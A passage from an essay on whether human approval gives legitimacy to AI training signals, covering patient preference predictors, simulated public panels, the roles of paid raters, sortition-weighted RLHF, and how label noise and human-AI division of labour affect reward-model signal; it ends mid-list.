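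In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler made a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor. Large surveys would record people's characteristics, values and experiences along with the treatments they would want, and a statistical model would estimate what a similar patient would choose. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, the proposal allowed for three degrees of influence:

- The prediction could simply inform the discussion between doctors and surrogates.
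- It could be a weak default, which stands unless a surrogate objects.
- It could be a strong default, which gives way only to compelling reasons to think that it contradicts the patient's values.

The software may be identical under both defaults, but a surrogate has veto power under the weak one and needs a convincing argument to prevail under the strong one.

Critics complained that such a model would treat a patient as a member of her demographic group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing a language model trained further on material from the patient herself, such as emails, health records or answers to earlier questions. Nobody had yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of this design when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring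 Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The closest was a machine-learning predictor built from survey data on 1,811 Swiss participants, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025). Its accuracy reached 70.6%, roughly the same as that of the surrogates in the older studies, though the questions differed.

Earp and colleagues are more encouraged by simulations of 1,052 people that Park and colleagues built from long interviews. The simulations matched participants' survey answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the simulations' 85% is relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers predicted correctly. If people repeated 80% of their answers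 after two weeks, a simulation at this level would match only 68% of their answers (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the surrogates' figure.

Predictions are also harder to check here than they would be for Steiner's committee, because an incapacitated patient cannot confirm them. If doctors withhold treatment, she may die, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on competent people, or on people close to losing capacity, and comparing their accuracy with that of surrogates rather than requiring certainty. That seems fair, since surrogates' predictions are hard to check for the same reasons.

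### Would a perfect predictor respect the patient?

Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that respecting a patient's autonomy is not the same as delivering the right treatment. He thinks preference predictors might still be worth having for other reasons, such as honouring who the patient is and easing the burden on her family.

Funer and Hempeler explain why predicting someone's approval differs from having it. Medical ethics ranks a patient's own earlier instructions, ideally in a written advance directive, above any inference about her wishes. This is partly because instructions are better evidence, an advantage that more accurate predictors could erode. But writing a directive is also an act of self-determination, which the patient has not performed even if a model predicts every word she would have written. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan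 Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary".

Earp and colleagues defend the proposal in *Respecting Formerly Autonomous Persons* (2025), a reply to Annoni. They agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but they treat respect as a matter of degree. Acting on a good prediction respects a patient who can't say what she wants more than acting on a poor guess does, but less than following her own instructions would. This is hard to dispute when she has left no instructions.

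In *Artificial intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) relate the disagreement to two meanings of autonomy. Accurate prediction helps if autonomy means authenticity, a fit between the decision and one's own preferences, but not if it means sovereignty, the exercise of one's own power to decide. They add that on the sovereignty view, a relative's decision is no better than a machine's, because the patient is not deciding in either case. Similarly, a human rater who guesses what users want is not exercising the users' power to decide, so replacing her with a better guesser does not take that power away from them.

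Earp and colleagues want their system to identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, rather than predict what she would actually choose. If a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse a drug that those values favoured, the system should not recommend refusal for that reason. This may well be the kindest course for an unconscious patient. But a similar system for people who can speak could overrule a refusal because it attributed the refusal to fear. Those people would then have lost their authority, judged by whose answer prevails.

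### The public can answer

Earp and colleagues recommend predicting what a patient wants when directives and the patient's present views are missing or insufficient, because an unconscious patient can't be asked. They also cite decades of disappointing efforts to get people to plan ahead. Members of the public can be asked, so a developer that could have sought their approval of a reward has chosen to predict it instead.

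Training may involve far more comparisons than the public has time to read, so people can't be asked about everything. But the medical proposals suggest how people could keep control over predictions they never check individually. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in advance whether they want a chosen surrogate or the population-based predictor to decide for them, so that anyone who chose the predictor would have consented to the method. Ballantyne and Style, in a commentary that Earp and colleagues take up, suggested that the personalised predictor could draft an advance directive. The person would correct and approve the draft while she was still able to, and so would be agreeing to the result itself. Both proposals rely heavily on prediction but still require the person's actual agreement.

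The public could treat an AI judge in the same way. People might authorise it to predict their preferences about the tone of condolences, while still deciding for themselves how a chatbot should present the arguments on assisted dying. They would have to be able to revoke that authorisation. Someone who let a model predict her preferences in 2026 has not agreed to accept whatever its successor predicts in 2030. She would have to renew the permission herself, even if the model predicted that she would.

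### Simulating the public at scale

In March 2023, Jan Leike, who then co-led alignment work at OpenAI, published a proposal for "importing society's values" on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Small panels of the public would deliberate on questions of value that AI systems face, and developers would train a language model on those deliberations. The model could then simulate such panels on new questions, running far more panels than anyone could convene.

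Leike proposed this as something developers could build in the medium term, and noted that he was not a social scientist. His examples include whether a chatbot should refuse to tell racist jokes and what it should say about abortion, as well as future decisions about which research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. The subtitle describes the scheme as a step towards "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. That would be the hypothetical approval of all humanity, whereas the process starts with panels of real people.

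A developer could learn more about public opinion from a faithful simulation than from a real panel. Suppose that 60% of the panels a fair lottery might select would approve a rule. A developer that convenes one panel has a 40% chance of getting the minority verdict. With a thousand independent simulated panels, it could estimate that share to within about three percentage points. But if the model made every panellist a little more polite or more liberal than real people, all thousand panels would share the error, and running more would not remove it.

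Real people would have to hold the original deliberations to give the model something to learn from. They would also have to deliberate again from time to time, especially on new kinds of question, so that the developer could compare their verdicts with the simulated ones. Both tasks use people's approval as evidence, and both would shrink as the model improved.

Even if the simulation had never been wrong, real people would still need to decide which questions to hand over to simulated panels, who may sit on the panels, and whether a simulated verdict takes effect when real people object. If the model made these decisions as well, it would be authorising itself. Real people could make them rarely, though, and for whole classes of question at once.

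A user who is not on the panel is not consulted, whether fifty real strangers decide for her or a simulation of them does. Real panellists can at least reject the question, insist on hearing another witness, or tell a newspaper that the developer ignored them. A simulated panellist can generate the same protest, but the developer can delete it and run the panel again. This difference helps the user only if the real panel's refusal can stop the developer from going ahead. Otherwise, the developer can ignore the panel almost as easily as it can delete a simulated protest.

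The need for actual approval also depends on the stakes. A simulated verdict on racist jokes might be acceptable if users could contest it and a real panel could reverse it. But approving a drug can harm patients in ways that a later reversal may not undo, so real people with the authority to refuse should decide before the approval takes effect.

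## Does a paid rater's approval carry anyone's consent or make anyone answerable?

Developers who keep people in the process usually hire them. A contractor signs up through an agency, reads instructions and chooses reply A over reply B. She has consented to do a job, but the grieving user has not consented to anything and never appointed her to agree on the user's behalf, as a patient might appoint a surrogate. If the contractor's approval makes the reward more legitimate, it must do so in some other way, which depends on what the developer hired her to do.

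### Three jobs for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for a rater's judgment: evidence, authority and *extension*. As evidence, it gives the designers a reason to believe something. As authority, it gives them a reason to act even if they still think the rater is mistaken. In extension, the rater answers as the designers would if they had time to read everything themselves, so they have no reason not to overrule her if they think she got a comparison wrong.

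Each job calls for a different way of running the process:

| Job | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other raters | One winner is usually enough |
| Evidence of facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether raters agree | One winner is usually enough |
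| Evidence of preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither check fits, since people's preferences differ | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative panel | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither check fits, since the panel sets the standard | By a fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

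Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose reply A and 40 choose reply B. If their job is to extend the designers' judgment, one group has misread what the designers want. If they are evidence of public preference, the split is the finding, and recording only a win for A would discard most of it. If they have authority, A may win by majority vote, but someone has to justify majority rule to the 40, especially if they lose every time.

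Raters often cannot tell whose standards they are meant to apply. OpenAI once told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean applying company policy, her own view or the community's standards. If different raters read it differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of all three.

### Hiring people who agree

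Evidence and authority can be combined, as in Estlund's comparison of democracy with jury trials, but Coyne calls authority and extension inconsistent. Representatives have authority only if their judgement is independent of the people they bind. Designers remove that independence when they select raters who agree with them, train raters on worked examples or override the raters' judgements.

Suppose a hiring test for raters contains 20 pairs of replies, and candidates must agree with the designers on at least 75% of them. Eight pairs offer a choice between comfort and advice, and the designers always choose comfort. The other twelve test whether the candidate can spot a plain error. A candidate who spots every error but always prefers advice agrees with the designers on 12 pairs, or 60%, and fails. A candidate who shares their preference for comfort but misses four errors agrees on 16 pairs,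 or 80%, and gets the job. If 40% of the public always preferred advice, none of them could become raters.

The same test would be sensible for extension, because the designers want people who share their taste. The problem comes when they later present those people's ratings as the public's choice.

### When could a panel bind a developer?

Coyne suggests that raters can acquire authority under two conditions. First, they must be a random or representative sample of the population. He borrows this idea from philosophers who argue for choosing legislators by lot, and finds it more plausible for a group than for one randomly chosen person. Second, the designers or their organisation must accept the raters' authority over them.

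The second condition answers the objection that raters cannot have authority over a company that recruits, instructs and pays them. Governments set up independent agencies and then leave them to decide. A developer could likewise choose the question and the counting rule, and then not interfere with the raters' decisions. The raters would be what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and its decisions would always give the developer a reason to train accordingly.

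He concedes that the developer's acceptance is seldom explicit, but says it can show in how the developer sets up the role. That seems too generous, because a developer that can quietly drop an unwelcome verdict has not bound itself to anything. An independent agency, by contrast, is usually backed by a statute. A public commitment made before the vote would be better evidence of acceptance.

Even a panel that met both conditions would not carry the users' consent, because only the developer's people would have agreed to its authority. Its claim to speak for users would rest on fair selection, meaning that every user, or people like them, had a chance to serve. That claim applies only to the population the developer drew the panel from, so a panel of American adults could hardly claim to speak for users in Brazil.

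### The contractors behind InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave an unusually full account of real raters. They were training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They selected them on four things:

- how often a candidate agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive
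- how often she agreed with their rankings of model outputs
- how well, in the researchers' opinion, she answered sensitive prompts herself
- which topics and cultural groups she felt able to judge

In "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the researchers screened contractors partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on two of the tests. The contractors then followed the researchers' written instructions and asked them about hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The contractors therefore applied priorities that the researchers had chosen and could change.

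The contractors were not a representative group either. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so a developer under the same constraint would need a way other than ordinary hiring to convene a representative panel. To save money, they also had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so many of the verdicts could have been different if another contractor had made them.

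The researchers wrote openly that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as those of the contractors, and they did not claim that either group was the right source. They also found that other contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate. This is some evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it, but it does not give those people standing to decide for anyone else.

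Coyne describes a different method used at Anthropic, also in 2022. The researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, which makes sense if raters are there to supply evidence. Coyne's clearest example of authority is "jury learning", which models each rater separately. It gives minorities a say that a simple majority would deny them, but whoever runs the system still decides which groups determine the result, and in what proportions.

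Outsiders often cannot find out even this much. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish, looked for similar details in Google's 2023 and 2024 reports on its Gemini models. Google mentioned considering gender, age, race and ethnicity in certain data work, but did not make clear whether this included preference ratings. The survey found no specific account of how Google trained or screened its raters, how many comparisons it collected or whether it discarded any. The ethics statement in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models, includes assurances of fair pay and clear guidelines and an admission that the rater pool may have introduced demographic or cultural bias, but no figures for the pay or the pool. In 2026, Coyne still found that technical reports often gave only partial justification, or none, for choices about raters.

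### Drawing raters by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to meet the condition that raters be representative. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The researchers obtained 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people using PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographic details along with their scores for chatbot replies.

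The researchers set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with a tolerance of 10% of each target, so a group that made up 20% of the population had to make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. Many panels of 145 people could meet these quotas, so they chose one by lottery. They designed the lottery to maximize the lowest chance any individual had of being picked.

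They then trained models in two ways. The "Hard Panel" version used only the 5,737 comparisons from the 145 people in one drawn panel and counted each person equally. The "Soft Panel" version kept everybody and weighted each rater in proportion to her chance of selection. If π is a rater's chance of selection and L is the model's average error on her comparisons, the soft version minimises the sum of π × L over all raters, divided by 145. This equals the hard version's objective averaged over every panel the lottery might draw, because each rater appears in a share π of those draws.

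The models were versions of Meta's Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers trained some models on the whole pool without weighting, and others on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the US. They judged the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped write in the Collective Constitutional AI project. GPT-5.2 generated 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times, in shuffled order.

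With the largest model, the Hard Panel version beat the version trained on the whole pool 61.8% of the time and the one trained on PRISM's US subset 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel version beat the whole-pool version 52.0% of the time, a small but statistically detectable lead. The versions ranked in the same order at all three model sizes.

The choice of raters clearly affected the models, but it is less clear that demographic balance explains the larger gap. The soft version aims at the average of all possible hard panels, so if balance were the only cause, the two should perform more alike. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, which may have happened to be a good one, and their margins of error do not account for that chance. Repetition could also have helped. Every model received the same number of training steps, so the panel's comparisons were repeated about twenty times, while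 those from the whole pool were used twice. When the Hard Panel version was trained for fewer steps, the models ranked in the same order and the gaps shrank a little.

The panel was a weaker source of authority than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US. The quotas also applied to each attribute separately, so a panel could meet its quotas for women and for people over 65 but include hardly any women over 65. The raters also hadn't agreed to represent anyone. They had scored replies for an earlier project, and no developer had promised to follow their verdicts.

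Sana and colleagues themselves caution that matching a population's demographics is not enough to make a process democratically legitimate. People who fill the same quota can hold very different values, and a panel may miss important viewpoints that age and religion don't predict. For example, a panel on assisted dying could meet every quota and still include nobody with a terminal illness.

### Screening for better reasoning

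Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend testing raters before hiring them and giving more weight to the reliable ones. They gave ten people a 20-question reasoning test, then asked them to mark GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice reasoning questions. When the raters marked the same answers a second time, high scorers repeated 92% of their verdicts and low scorers 45%. High scorers differed from an expert's marking on 8% of items, and low scorers on 34%.

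The sample of ten people is very small, and one psychology doctoral student supplied all the expert answers. The questions also had correct answers, so the experiment is at most evidence that people who reason well are better at marking reasoning questions, and it says little about who should decide how to comfort the bereaved.

If the result did hold for evaluative tasks, screening would make the ratings better evidence but the panel less representative, since people who do badly on reasoning tests also use chatbots and live with the results. If a developer weighted raters in proportion to their consistency, each high scorer would have about twice the influence of a low scorer (0.92 against 0.45). This is much like giving economists extra votes, and Estlund's objection to that would also apply.

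Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the result in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets did not cancel out as random noise would, and that filtering out the least consistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They have good reason to worry about these raters, because someone who clicks without forming a view isn't supplying evidence and doesn't seem to be exercising authority either. But a developer that wants a representative panel can give its members more time and clearer information before it considers removing them, as a court does with jurors.

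### How much do principles leave open?

A developer might try to limit a rater's power by writing down principles for her to apply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies how much room for judgement such principles leave. Suppose the principle is to put comfort before advice unless the user asks for advice. The grieving user has said that she cannot bring herself to empty her father's flat. The wording of the principle does not settle whether that is a request for advice, so whoever compares replies A and B has to decide.

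The researchers took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI and two public sets of human comparisons about safety. For each pair of replies, GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured, if either. In 15–20% of pairs, some principles favoured one reply and some the other, so a rater had to choose which principles to prioritise. In others, no principle favoured either reply, so the rater had no guidance from them.

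When the principles did agree, human raters still chose the other reply in 28.9% of cases in one dataset. In the second, they did so in 14–20% of cases, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That is harsh, because the figures measure how often raters departed from GPT-4o's reading of 21 principles they had not seen or been asked to apply, and GPT-4o may have misread some of them.

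Replacing the raters with an AI judge would not remove this discretion. In the first dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the principles' agreed verdict in only 9.3% of cases. (GPT-4o did so in fewer than 1%, but it was being compared with its own readings.) When principles conflicted, however, the AI systems resolved the conflicts differently from people. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each one won. Claude's ranking reversed the human raters' order for 36.6% of pairs of principles, and DeepSeek-V3's did so for 52.8%. These models are older, but the results show that a developer can change which values win by changing the judge, without rewriting the principles.

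A panel's priorities can also get lost in training. A reward model based on Llama-3 learned the human raters' ranking fairly well, reversing 14.3% of pairs. The language model then trained with it reversed 71.2%, slightly more than before that training. The researchers measured this by asking the model which of two replies it preferred, so its own writing may have followed the raters more closely. Even so, a developer that has promised to follow a panel cannot show that it kept the promise just by training on the panel's ratings, and has to check the finished model as well.

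### Who answers for a bad reply?

Judges also have discretion, but they usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse them. A rater clicks without giving a reason, and a user who later gets a bad reply has no way to appeal.

This makes it easy for a developer to use its raters to avoid responsibility. In 2019 the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham coined the term *agency laundering* for obscuring one's responsibility for an action by handing it to a technology or process, and thereby keeping others from demanding an account. Their cases include software that evaluates schoolteachers, but human raters can serve the same purpose. Suppose a chatbot sends the grieving user to a fraudulent counselling service, and the developer replies that independent human raters had preferred answers of this kind. That could be true even if the developer wrote the raters' instructions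 and turned away candidates who disagreed with it. Coyne warns of a similar problem when a developer advertises its raters as experts or representatives but in practice uses them to extend its own judgement. Responsibility then appears to pass partly to the raters, though the developer has kept most of it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, although she had little control over the system, and the system's reputation survives. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A rater could end up in this position. She may have seen two sample replies months earlier, neither of which mentioned counselling. InstructGPT's contractors could not see where people would read the outputs they were judging. If the developer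 blames the failure on poor ratings, it can drop her from the pool, and she has no public way to defend herself.

The comparison is limited because Elish wrote about operators who were close to the system when it failed, such as pilots, and an anonymous contractor is harder for the public to blame by name. A reviewer who has to sign off on each new model would be more exposed to blame, particularly if she had no real power to refuse.

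Coyne sees an advantage in leaving decisions with the developer. If raters only extend the developer's judgement, it can overrule them at any time and cannot blame them for the outcome. Once it treats them as experts or representatives, it has a reason not to interfere, and responsibility spreads. He suggests it may be better to keep responsibility in one place, so that somebody is still responsible when a model causes harm. This is a serious argument against handing power to a panel, but it helps the people harmed only if a court, regulator or someone else outside the company can hold the developer to account. It also doesn't justify the developer's power.

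He proposes giving raters different jobs for different questions. He would mostly let developers follow their own preferences on tone and style, because the product is theirs and their reputation is at stake. He would consult people who know the subject about factual accuracy, and the community about offensiveness. He thinks developers should seek binding input from the public on politically controversial questions.

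Under this scheme, a panel would decide whether the chatbot may take a side on assisted dying, as reply D does. It is harder to say who should decide whether the chatbot comforts a mourner or advises her. That choice affects her more than the choice between a cheerful and a neutral tone would, but she can always say whether she wants comfort or advice.

A developer can give a panel authority over reply D and still have things to answer for. Jurors do not normally have to justify their verdict, but the court has to answer for how it selected them, what evidence it let them hear and whether it carried out their decision. A developer could answer for the same things. If the panel chose reply C and the finished model kept producing reply D, the developer would have to explain why.

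## How much training signal does human approval cost?

A developer that lets a panel overrule its AI judge for the sake of legitimacy may get a worse model, depending on the standard for a correct reply. Suppose the panel votes that the chatbot should answer the question about assisted dying with reply C, which leaves the conclusion to the user, but the AI judge scores reply D higher. If the panel's verdict is the standard, the AI judge is wrong, and the developer loses no accuracy by following the panel.

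Relying on human approval loses training signal only when people and the AI judge are both trying to match some other standard. This can happen even where people have authority. If the standard is what most of a country's adults would choose, and the developer can afford to ask only one of them about each pair, that person's answer is an estimate of what the others would say, and an AI judge may estimate it better.

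Suppose everyone accepts such a standard, the judge matches it on 80% of pairs and each rater on 65%, and their errors are all independent. The figures are illustrative, though 65% is about the rate at which people sided with the majority in *STATe-of-Thoughts*.

### Why unreliable labels lose so much

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the well-developed theory of learning from labels that are sometimes wrong. In the simplest case, random classification noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Diochnos explains why this noise preserves the expected ordering of candidate models. The model that makes the fewest real mistakes also disagrees least, on average, with the noisy labels.

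But noise in the labels shrinks the measured difference between candidate reward models. If one model is wrong on 10% of pairs and another on 20%, the gap between them is ten points. Scored against labels that are right 80% of the time, they would disagree with 26% and 32% of the labels, a gap of six points. Against labels that are right 65% of the time, they would disagree with 38% and 41%, a gap of three.

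In general, the gap shrinks to 2p − 1 times its original size, where p is the accuracy of the labels. Chance variation falls only with the square root of the sample size, so when the gap halves, the developer needs four times as many labels to be equally sure which model is better. The usable signal in each pair is therefore roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², which is 0.36 for the judge, 0.09 for a rater and zero for a coin flip.

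*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) has the same factor in a formula for how many crowd labels are enough to learn a rule. The number grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate, or 1 − p. This is an upper bound, so a particular dataset may need far fewer. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses the same kind of noise rate for comparisons between replies.

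A developer can estimate a rater's signal from how often raters agree, without knowing any right answers. If two raters are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that figure and subtracting one gives the signal, (2p − 1)². InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which implies a signal of 0.46 and an accuracy of 84%. Raters comparing arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* agreed 56% of the time, which implies a signal of 0.12 and an accuracy of 67%. On an evaluative task, however, this method treats differences of taste as errors.

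### What each arrangement costs

The developer could involve people at several points. The table compares the signal under each arrangement with the signal from the AI judge alone, first for the judge that is right on 80% of pairs and then for a better one. Raters are right on 65% of pairs in both cases.

| Arrangement | Human verdicts per pair | Signal if the judge is right on 80% | Signal if the judge is right on 95% |
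|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One rater replaces the judge | 1 | 25% | 11% |
| Raters label a random fifth of pairs | 0.2 | 81% | 75% |
| A rater's disagreement removes the pair | 1 | 95% | 70% |
| The same veto, on a random fifth of pairs | 0.2 | 98% | 94% |
| A majority of seven raters replaces the judge | 7 | 100% | 44% |
| Seven raters and the judge vote, weighted by accuracy | 7 | 146% | 101% |

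Replacing the first judge with one rater leaves a quarter of the signal, so the developer would need four times as many pairs to make up the loss. If raters label a random fifth of the pairs and the judge labels the rest, overall accuracy falls to 77% and the signal falls to 81% of its original level. The signal would be 85% if the developer recorded who labelled each pair and gave the human labels less weight.

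The veto removes surprisingly little of the training signal. The judge and the rater agree on 59% of pairs (both right on 52%, both wrong on 7%), so the verdicts they agree on are right 88% of the time. The developer keeps fewer pairs, but their verdicts are more accurate, and they carry about 95% of the original signal. Collecting about 5% more pairs could make up the difference. If the rater's verdict instead replaced the judge's whenever they disagreed, she would in effect decide every pair, and the signal would drop to 25% of the original.

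The veto does more harm to the training signal as the judge improves. When the judge is right on 95% of pairs, most of what a rater removes is good data. With a weaker judge, right on 72% of pairs, the same veto would instead add about 25% to the signal.

### How many raters is a judge worth?

Replacing the first judge with seven raters gives about the same accuracy but discards the judge's verdict, so the developer would do better to count both. If errors are independent and both replies are equally likely to be right beforehand, each verdict multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen reply by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the verdict is correct. This factor is 4 for the judge and about 1.86 for a rater.

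Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each verdict can be treated as a vote with weight ln(p/(1 − p)). The judge's weight is 1.39 and a rater's is 0.62, so the judge counts as much as about 2.2 raters. Two raters who oppose the judge cannot outvote it, but three can, and they are then right about 62% of the time. With seven raters, the combined verdict is right on 86% of pairs, which gives the 146% in the table.

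If the judge's accuracy rises to 95%, its verdict carries nearly as much weight as the votes of five raters. Seven raters then change the verdict only when at least six of them oppose it, and they add about 1% to the signal.

These weights make sense only for the evidence role. Members of a panel with authority have equal votes because of their standing, so a developer cannot give the AI judge 2.2 votes on that panel merely because it predicts well.

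### What lost signal does to a trained model

A reward model trained on plenty of data may be barely less accurate after losing a fifth of the signal. *Aligning to Illusions* tested the effect of lost signal on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of pairs. Swapping 10% leaves 64% of the signal by the (2p − 1)² rule, yet the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% leaves 16%, and the accuracy of one model was still above 61%. Its accuracy fell to chance only when half the pairs were swapped, which leaves no signal.

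Some of the damage can be missed by measuring accuracy alone, though. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies shrank steadily as the researchers swapped more labels. With 10% of labels swapped, the models had already reversed 11% of their preferences. Reinforcement learning uses the scores, so a developer that checks only how often the reward model picks the right reply could miss a change in the training signal.

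*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar resilience with graded labels, where raters say how much better one reply is than another. With 25% random label noise, the average score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804. With entirely random labels, it fell to 0.532, close to chance. Scores on the safety questions fell least, perhaps because raters' preferences there are clearer. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that neural networks could learn despite very heavy noise if they had enough clean labels, but that noisy labels always did worse than the same number of clean ones.

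On this evidence, a developer with abundant data could probably give people a veto, or let them decide a random fifth of the pairs, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Accuracy would be harder to maintain on narrow subjects with few comparisons. However, all these experiments introduced errors at random, and people's errors tend to follow patterns.

### When people make the same mistakes

Suppose the shorter reply is better in a fifth of pairs, but every rater picks the longer one. On the remaining pairs, they are always right. Each rater is then 80% accurate, and so is a majority vote, however many raters take part. A reward model trained on their choices will learn to favour length. An AI judge may have the same bias, in which case letting raters veto its choices won't help, because they will agree with its mistakes.

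Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for labels of this kind. An influence function estimates how much each training comparison raised or lowered a model's error on a small trusted set. They changed the labels on 6.56% of 15,000 comparisons to favour long replies and, in a separate test, on 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Their method detected the changed labels better than GPT-4o did. When people examined 100 comparisons it flagged in the original data, they judged 47 mislabelled.

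Those 100 were chosen because they were suspected errors, not at random, so the figure doesn't give the overall error rate. The trusted set also determines what counts as an error. For length, Min and colleagues used a set whose preferred replies were helpful and short. A developer that thought mourners should get longer replies would build a different set and flag different labels.

Errors also cluster on certain questions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A single error rate for all pairs therefore misdescribes the data. If "noisy" includes verdicts on questions where people reasonably differ, some of the labels counted in that 38.97% are not errors.

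*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why people disagree, using a sample of the same Anthropic comparisons. Where annotators agreed least, it attributes 37% of the disagreement to different thresholds (how bad a fault must be before it counts), 29% to different criteria and 28% to the subjectivity of the question. The remaining 6% covers everything else, including plain mistakes. If reviewers' objections have similar causes, a veto that discards disputed pairs will mostly discard pairs on which people differ in taste or values.

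This problem is worse than it looks from the 95% in the table. Suppose the judge picks reply D in 500 pairs like the one about assisted dying, and reviewers object to half of its verdicts. The developer drops those 250 pairs, and the remaining 250 all record a win for D, so the training data is unanimous even though the reviewers were evenly divided. If the developer had recorded the reviewers' own preferences, the reward model would have trained on 250 wins for each side and learned to score them equally. Discarding the pairs reviewers object to can weaken the judge's influence on a contested subject, but it can't teach the reward model to favor the other side.

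A veto works better when both replies are bad. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both replies gave harmful advice or false information. The original raters could not reject both, so their choice was more or less arbitrary. A reviewer with a veto could remove such a pair without losing any useful training signal.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

So far the developer has either chosen pairs for people at random or shown them every pair. It could instead send them the pairs on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. One method in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is to combine labels from human and AI raters. Jain and colleagues tested the idea on fact-checking in *Human AI complementarity*.

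The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's replies to users and asked whether each was accurate. The standard was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. Separately, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without AI help, with about 5.5 verdicts counted for each sentence.

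Individuals were right 75.1% of the time on average, the majority 80.6% and the judge 87.7%. If people had erred independently, a majority vote among five or six would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority achieved little more than a third of that expected gain over one person, presumably because some sentences mislead nearly everyone. If the seven raters in the illustration shared errors to the same extent, their majority would be right on about 71% of pairs rather than 80%, and would provide a little under half of the judge's signal.

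The researchers then let the human majority decide whenever the judge's confidence was 62% or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those sentences, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, which by the (2p − 1)² rule is about 9% more signal than the judge supplied alone. People were less accurate than the judge overall, but they improved the result because they decided only the sentences on which the judge had low confidence.

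Jain and colleagues also tried giving people help from the AI. They compared nine kinds of assistance with none, using separate groups of raters, and looked at the same 280 sentences:

- **No help.** Raters were right 67.3% of the time.
- **Search results and selected quotations.** Accuracy rose to 73.3%. Raters did better when the judge's own verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong.
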